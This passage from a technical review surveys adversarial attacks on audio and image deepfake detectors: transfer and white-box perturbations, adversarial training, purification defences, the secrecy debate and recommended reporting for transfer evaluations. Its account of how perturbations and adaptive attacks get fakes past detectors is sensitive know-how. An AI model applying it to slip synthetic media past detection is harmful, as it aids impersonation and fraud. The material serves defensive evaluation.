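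There is also reason to doubt the white-box result. FGSM perturbations computed on SpecRNet raised the hardened LCNN's EER to 0.1516 on average, but those computed on the hardened LCNN itself raised it only to 0.1069. An attacker with full access could also use the SpecRNet perturbations, so the true white-box EER must be at least as high as the SpecRNet figure. Adversarial training can make white-box attacks less effective by distorting the gradients near each recording until they no longer point in useful directions, which is called gradient masking. Transfer attacks are therefore a useful check on a white-box evaluation.

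The two surrogates had no adversarial training. A transfer attacker who knew about the defence could adversarially train a surrogate too, which might bring its gradients closer to the target's. The experiment did not test this.

### Adversarial training when surrogate and target differ

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* tests adversarial training on five image detectors and three attacks: FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which targets both pixels and frequencies. All five were trained on FaceForensics++, a set of manipulated face videos. In the adversarially trained versions, perturbed images made up 20% of the training set. Some versions used perturbations computed on their own architecture, and others used perturbations from several architectures.

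The table gives average attack success rates over the three attacks. Celeb-DF is another set of face swaps.

| Adversarial training | Surrogate of same design, FaceForensics++ | Surrogate of different design, FaceForensics++ | Same design, Celeb-DF | Different design, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
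| PGD, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On FaceForensics++, adversarial training worked well, and using perturbations from several architectures gave much better protection against a surrogate of a different design. But the attacker's surrogates were the same five networks that had supplied the training perturbations, and a real attacker might use a network the developer had not anticipated. The paper tested unseen attacks but not unseen surrogates. When a detector had trained on only FGSM and FPBA, PGD perturbations from a different design still succeeded 39.5% of the time, compared with 89.8% without adversarial training.

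The 1.1% comes from a transfer attack, although the paper describes it as a white-box result. The researchers computed all the test perturbations on the original detectors and never attacked the hardened ones directly. The attacker in this test therefore has an unhardened copy of the target, which is realistic if a developer publishes a model and later hardens the deployed version.

On Celeb-DF, adversarial training appears useless or slightly harmful, and the paper concludes that it can fail or even backfire when the attacker's and defender's datasets differ. The experiment doesn't quite test that, because surrogates and targets were both trained on FaceForensics++ and only the test images changed. These columns therefore don't show what happens when an attacker trains a surrogate on a different dataset from the defender's.

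The Celeb-DF figures also include images that the detectors got wrong without any attack. If a detector misses a share $M$ of fakes before the attack, those fakes stay missed, and the attack fools a share $A$ of the rest, then the total share missed is

$$M+(1-M)A .$$

With invented values of 40% for $M$ and 20% for $A$, the total is 52%. Halving $A$ through adversarial training would lower the total only to 46%. The detectors were much less accurate on Celeb-DF than on FaceForensics++, so the errors counted in $M$ may hide part of the benefit. Without adversarial training, PGD succeeded only 65.1% of the time in the same-design case on Celeb-DF, compared with 99.6% on FaceForensics++. The Celeb-DF rate is oddly low for what the paper describes as a white-box attack, and the paper does not explain the gap.

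Clean performance hardly changed. The chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real image was 95.4% before training and between 94.3% and 95.5% afterwards on FaceForensics++, and it rose slightly on Celeb-DF. LCNN's clean performance fell much more in 2022, possibly because its training used a larger share of altered examples, but the networks, data and procedures also differed.

### Hardened audio detectors

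*D-CAPTCHA++* reports a larger improvement against transferred perturbations than the 2022 experiment did. Perturbations from its LCNN surrogate succeeded 32.26% of the time on average before adversarial training, about 6.8% after training with 20 PGD steps, and 2.27% after training with 40. The paper doesn't give the hardened detectors' error on clean audio, so the training may have raised it, as it did for LCNN.

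The surrogate's training labels came from 51,270 queries to the target detectors. The paper doesn't describe a test in which an attacker queries the hardened detectors and trains a new surrogate on their outputs, so it is hard to know how much of the protection would last.

*D-CAPTCHA++* also recommends spectral features as a defence against transferred perturbations, but its own detector results don't support this. The surrogate used LFCC, and the attack succeeded most often, 41.87% of the time, against SpecRNet, the only target that also used LFCC. It succeeded about 36% of the time against the two raw-waveform networks. These results suggest using features that the attacker's surrogate doesn't use, but a developer can't know in advance which those are.

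There is less evidence on detectors with pretrained speech encoders, which now lead the benchmarks. *DeePen* (2025) retrained a detector built on wav2vec 2.0 with one, several or all of a set of 17 audio attacks. Training on a single attack sometimes also helped against seemingly unrelated ones. That is encouraging, but a transfer attacker can compute new perturbations on any surrogate, so a developer cannot train on all of them as they can with a fixed list.

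### Processing the audio before detection

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and requires access to the model. An operator who has bought a detector can instead change the audio before the detector receives it, for example by resampling or filtering. This may remove small perturbations, which are often fragile.

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses this fragility to protect speech recognisers. It transcribes each recording before and after a transformation, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. Ordinary speech usually produces similar transcripts, but a perturbation designed to insert a command may stop working after the transformation.

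Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, all five transformations worked well. The researchers then designed an attack for someone who knew everything about it. This attacker looks for a perturbation that produces the chosen sentence $\tau$ both with and without the transformation $g$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\|\delta\|_2^2+\ell(x+\delta,\tau)+\ell(g(x+\delta),\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon .$$

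$\ell$ measures how far the recogniser is from outputting the sentence, and $c$ sets the penalty for loud perturbations. The table gives the probability that an attacked recording causes a bigger difference between transcripts than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the largest change the informed attack makes to any audio sample, averaged across recordings, on a scale where samples run from about −32,768 to 32,767.

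| Transformation | Attacker unaware | Attacker informed | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the sampling rate, then restore it | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 |
| Round the samples to fewer values | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 |
| Filter out low and high frequencies | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 |
| Rebuild the audio from a mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 500 |
| Same, louder attack | – | 0.48 | 2,461 |
| Rebuild the audio from a model of the vocal tract | 1.00 | 0.94 | 500 |
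| Same, louder attack | – | 0.21 | 2,167 |

Without a defence, the attack needed a change of only 81. Three of the five defences looked almost perfect until the attacker knew about them, and then they were worse than having no defence. The other two forced the attacker to make clearly audible changes. Testing against an attacker who was unaware of the defences would not have distinguished the two groups.

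These transformations would probably protect deepfake detectors less, because an attacker has to change only one score rather than get a whole sentence right. Hussain and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, where informed attackers had already broken similar defences. Rebuilding the audio could also erase the traces of synthesis that a detector relies on, or add new ones to real speech.

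*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) tries to avoid that damage. Its defence adds noise to a recording's spectrogram, then reconstructs a clean version with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the evidence that a recording is fake. The system therefore purifies each recording lightly at first and compares the detector's scores before and after. It keeps the original score if the change is small, and otherwise purifies the recording much more strongly and scores it again.

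The defence leaves the detector unchanged, so an operator could in principle place the defence in front of a detector that has a pretrained encoder. Kayhan and Yan report that it outperformed nine existing defences on three detectors, barely affected unaltered recordings and still worked when the attacker knew about it.

They also argue that a defence that works against white-box attackers covers weaker ones. That doesn't always follow, since the hardened LCNN resisted FGSM perturbations computed on itself better than those computed on SpecRNet. This defence could have a similar weakness, because it looks for perturbations that light purification disrupts. A transferred perturbation that uses the whole budget may survive light purification and never trigger the stronger step. Only a test with transferred perturbations would show whether this happens.

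For a transfer attacker, any such transformation is one more preprocessing step to reproduce in the surrogate or average over.

### The argument over secrecy

Based on their attacks on open-source detectors, Liu and colleagues recommend limiting query rates, restricting public access to models and their internal workings, and keeping the composition of the training data confidential. Mamede and colleagues conclude from their study of 60 image detectors that hiding model and training-data details "does not establish black-box robustness".

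The advice on models is well supported, since white-box attacks need the weights and usually do far more damage than transfer attacks. Withholding the weights is probably the most valuable form of secrecy for a developer.

The case for hiding the training data is weaker. Liu and colleagues base it on the finding that detectors did badly on speech from generators missing from their training data, so an attacker who knew which generators were included could choose a different one. But their experiments never compared attackers who had this knowledge with attackers who did not, and all their surrogates shared the target's training set. An attacker may not need this knowledge either, since a newly released generator is unlikely to be in any detector's training data.

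Mamede and colleagues provide better evidence that secrecy has some value, though they warn against relying on it. Their attacks worked better when the surrogate had more in common with the target, so an attacker who can't match the target is worse off. Their warning is based mainly on the stricter oracle, which had the target's scores, and they acknowledge this by writing that secrecy is not enough against attackers who can probe the target. An attacker without feedback would do worse, but how much worse depends on how well they choose a surrogate.

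Both positions can therefore be true: an attacker with less information succeeds less often, and a developer can't infer robustness from secrecy. A detector can be safer because its training data is secret and still be easy to fool for an attacker who guesses well.

Kayhan and Yan justify giving their attacker full access to the detector by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Most of their tests don't fully meet this standard, because the attacker knows the detector but not the defence. Their separate test with an attacker who is informed about the defence comes closer.

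The principle fits detectors imperfectly because a detector has nothing quite like a cryptographic key. A key is random, so knowing how someone else generated theirs doesn't help an attacker guess it, and the owner can quickly replace a leaked one. A detector's weights are secret too, but they result from training on data that may be public, and anyone who trains a model in a similar way gets some of the same weaknesses. Retraining after a leak takes far longer than changing a key, and perturbations computed on the old model may still fool the new one.

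Secrecy also makes independent testing harder. An outside evaluator without the weights can run only transfer and query attacks, and if these fail, the evaluator can't tell whether the detector is robust or the surrogates were poor. A buyer then has to rely on the vendor's account of its own product, as with the tests of commercial detectors by Resemble AI and Neural Defend. A determined attacker may have a former employee's copy of the model, so secrecy can hinder honest testers more than it hinders the most dangerous attackers.

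A developer can avoid this without publishing the weights. Kerckhoffs's principle is about what a designer should assume attackers know, and it doesn't require a company to release anything. The developer can give an evaluator the weights under a confidentiality agreement, have the detector tested as if attackers had them too, and publish the results. Secrecy then adds some protection, but the published robustness figure doesn't depend on it. If a detector is open source, built on a public encoder and trained on ASVspoof data, there is little left to keep secret, so the white-box result is the one that matters.

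### What a transfer evaluation should report

An evaluation should use several surrogates and report them separately. If $A_s$ is the attack success rate with surrogate $s$, and $A_{\text{any}}$ is the share of fakes for which at least one of the $K$ altered versions passes, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s}A_s\;\le\;\max_s A_s\;\le\;A_{\text{any}} .$$

Suppose an evaluator attacks ten fakes that the target caught. Attacks made with surrogate A get fakes 1, 2 and 3 through, those made with surrogate B get 3 and 4 through, and those made with surrogate C get only 5 through. An attacker who picks a surrogate at random can expect the average success rate, 20%. One who knows enough about the target to pick the best surrogate gets 30%. Five of the ten fakes pass in at least one version, but reaching that 50% requires feedback from the target. All three figures are useful if the evaluator says which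 attacker each one applies to. None of them covers an attacker who combines the surrogates to compute a single perturbation, which needs a separate test.

The evaluator should state what each surrogate shares with the target: the training files or only the datasets' names, the pretrained encoder, the type of input, and the preprocessing operations and their parameters. If the surrogates share nothing with the target, a low success rate may reflect poor surrogates more than a robust target. If the target has a defence, the evaluator should also state whether the attacker knew about it and built it into the surrogates.

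Evaluators should report clean error with every result under attack, measured on the same recordings and, for a defended detector, both before and after the defence. Without the clean EERs, LCNN's result against RawNet3 would look like a failure of adversarial training, and its white-box result would look like an improvement with almost no drawback. To keep errors the target already made out of the attack success rate, evaluators should count only fakes that the target caught before the attack, alter only fakes, and fix the threshold in advance.

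An evaluation should specify the norm and value of the perturbation budget and include some measure of how the altered audio sounds. Preferably, it should report results at several budgets, because the benefit of shared data or a shared encoder can depend on the budget. It should also test random noise of the same loudness to show how much the surrogate contributed.

Finally, the report should state whether the attacker received any feedback from the target at any stage, including labels used to train the surrogate, scores used to choose between finished perturbations, and responses to queries made during the attack.

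Most of this fits in a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "The attacker made no queries and did not know about the target's defence. We trained three surrogates (LCNN with LFCC, AASIST, and a classifier on WavLM) on the ASVspoof 2019 training set, which the target also used. The surrogates shared the target's resampling and four-second trimming but not its silence removal. We used an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001 and a threshold fixed on clean data. Before the attack, the target missed 4% of 1,000 fakes. Of the 960 it caught, 18% passed when attacked with the best surrogate and 27% passed with at least one of the three. The average across surrogates was 9%. Random noise of equal loudness got 1% through."
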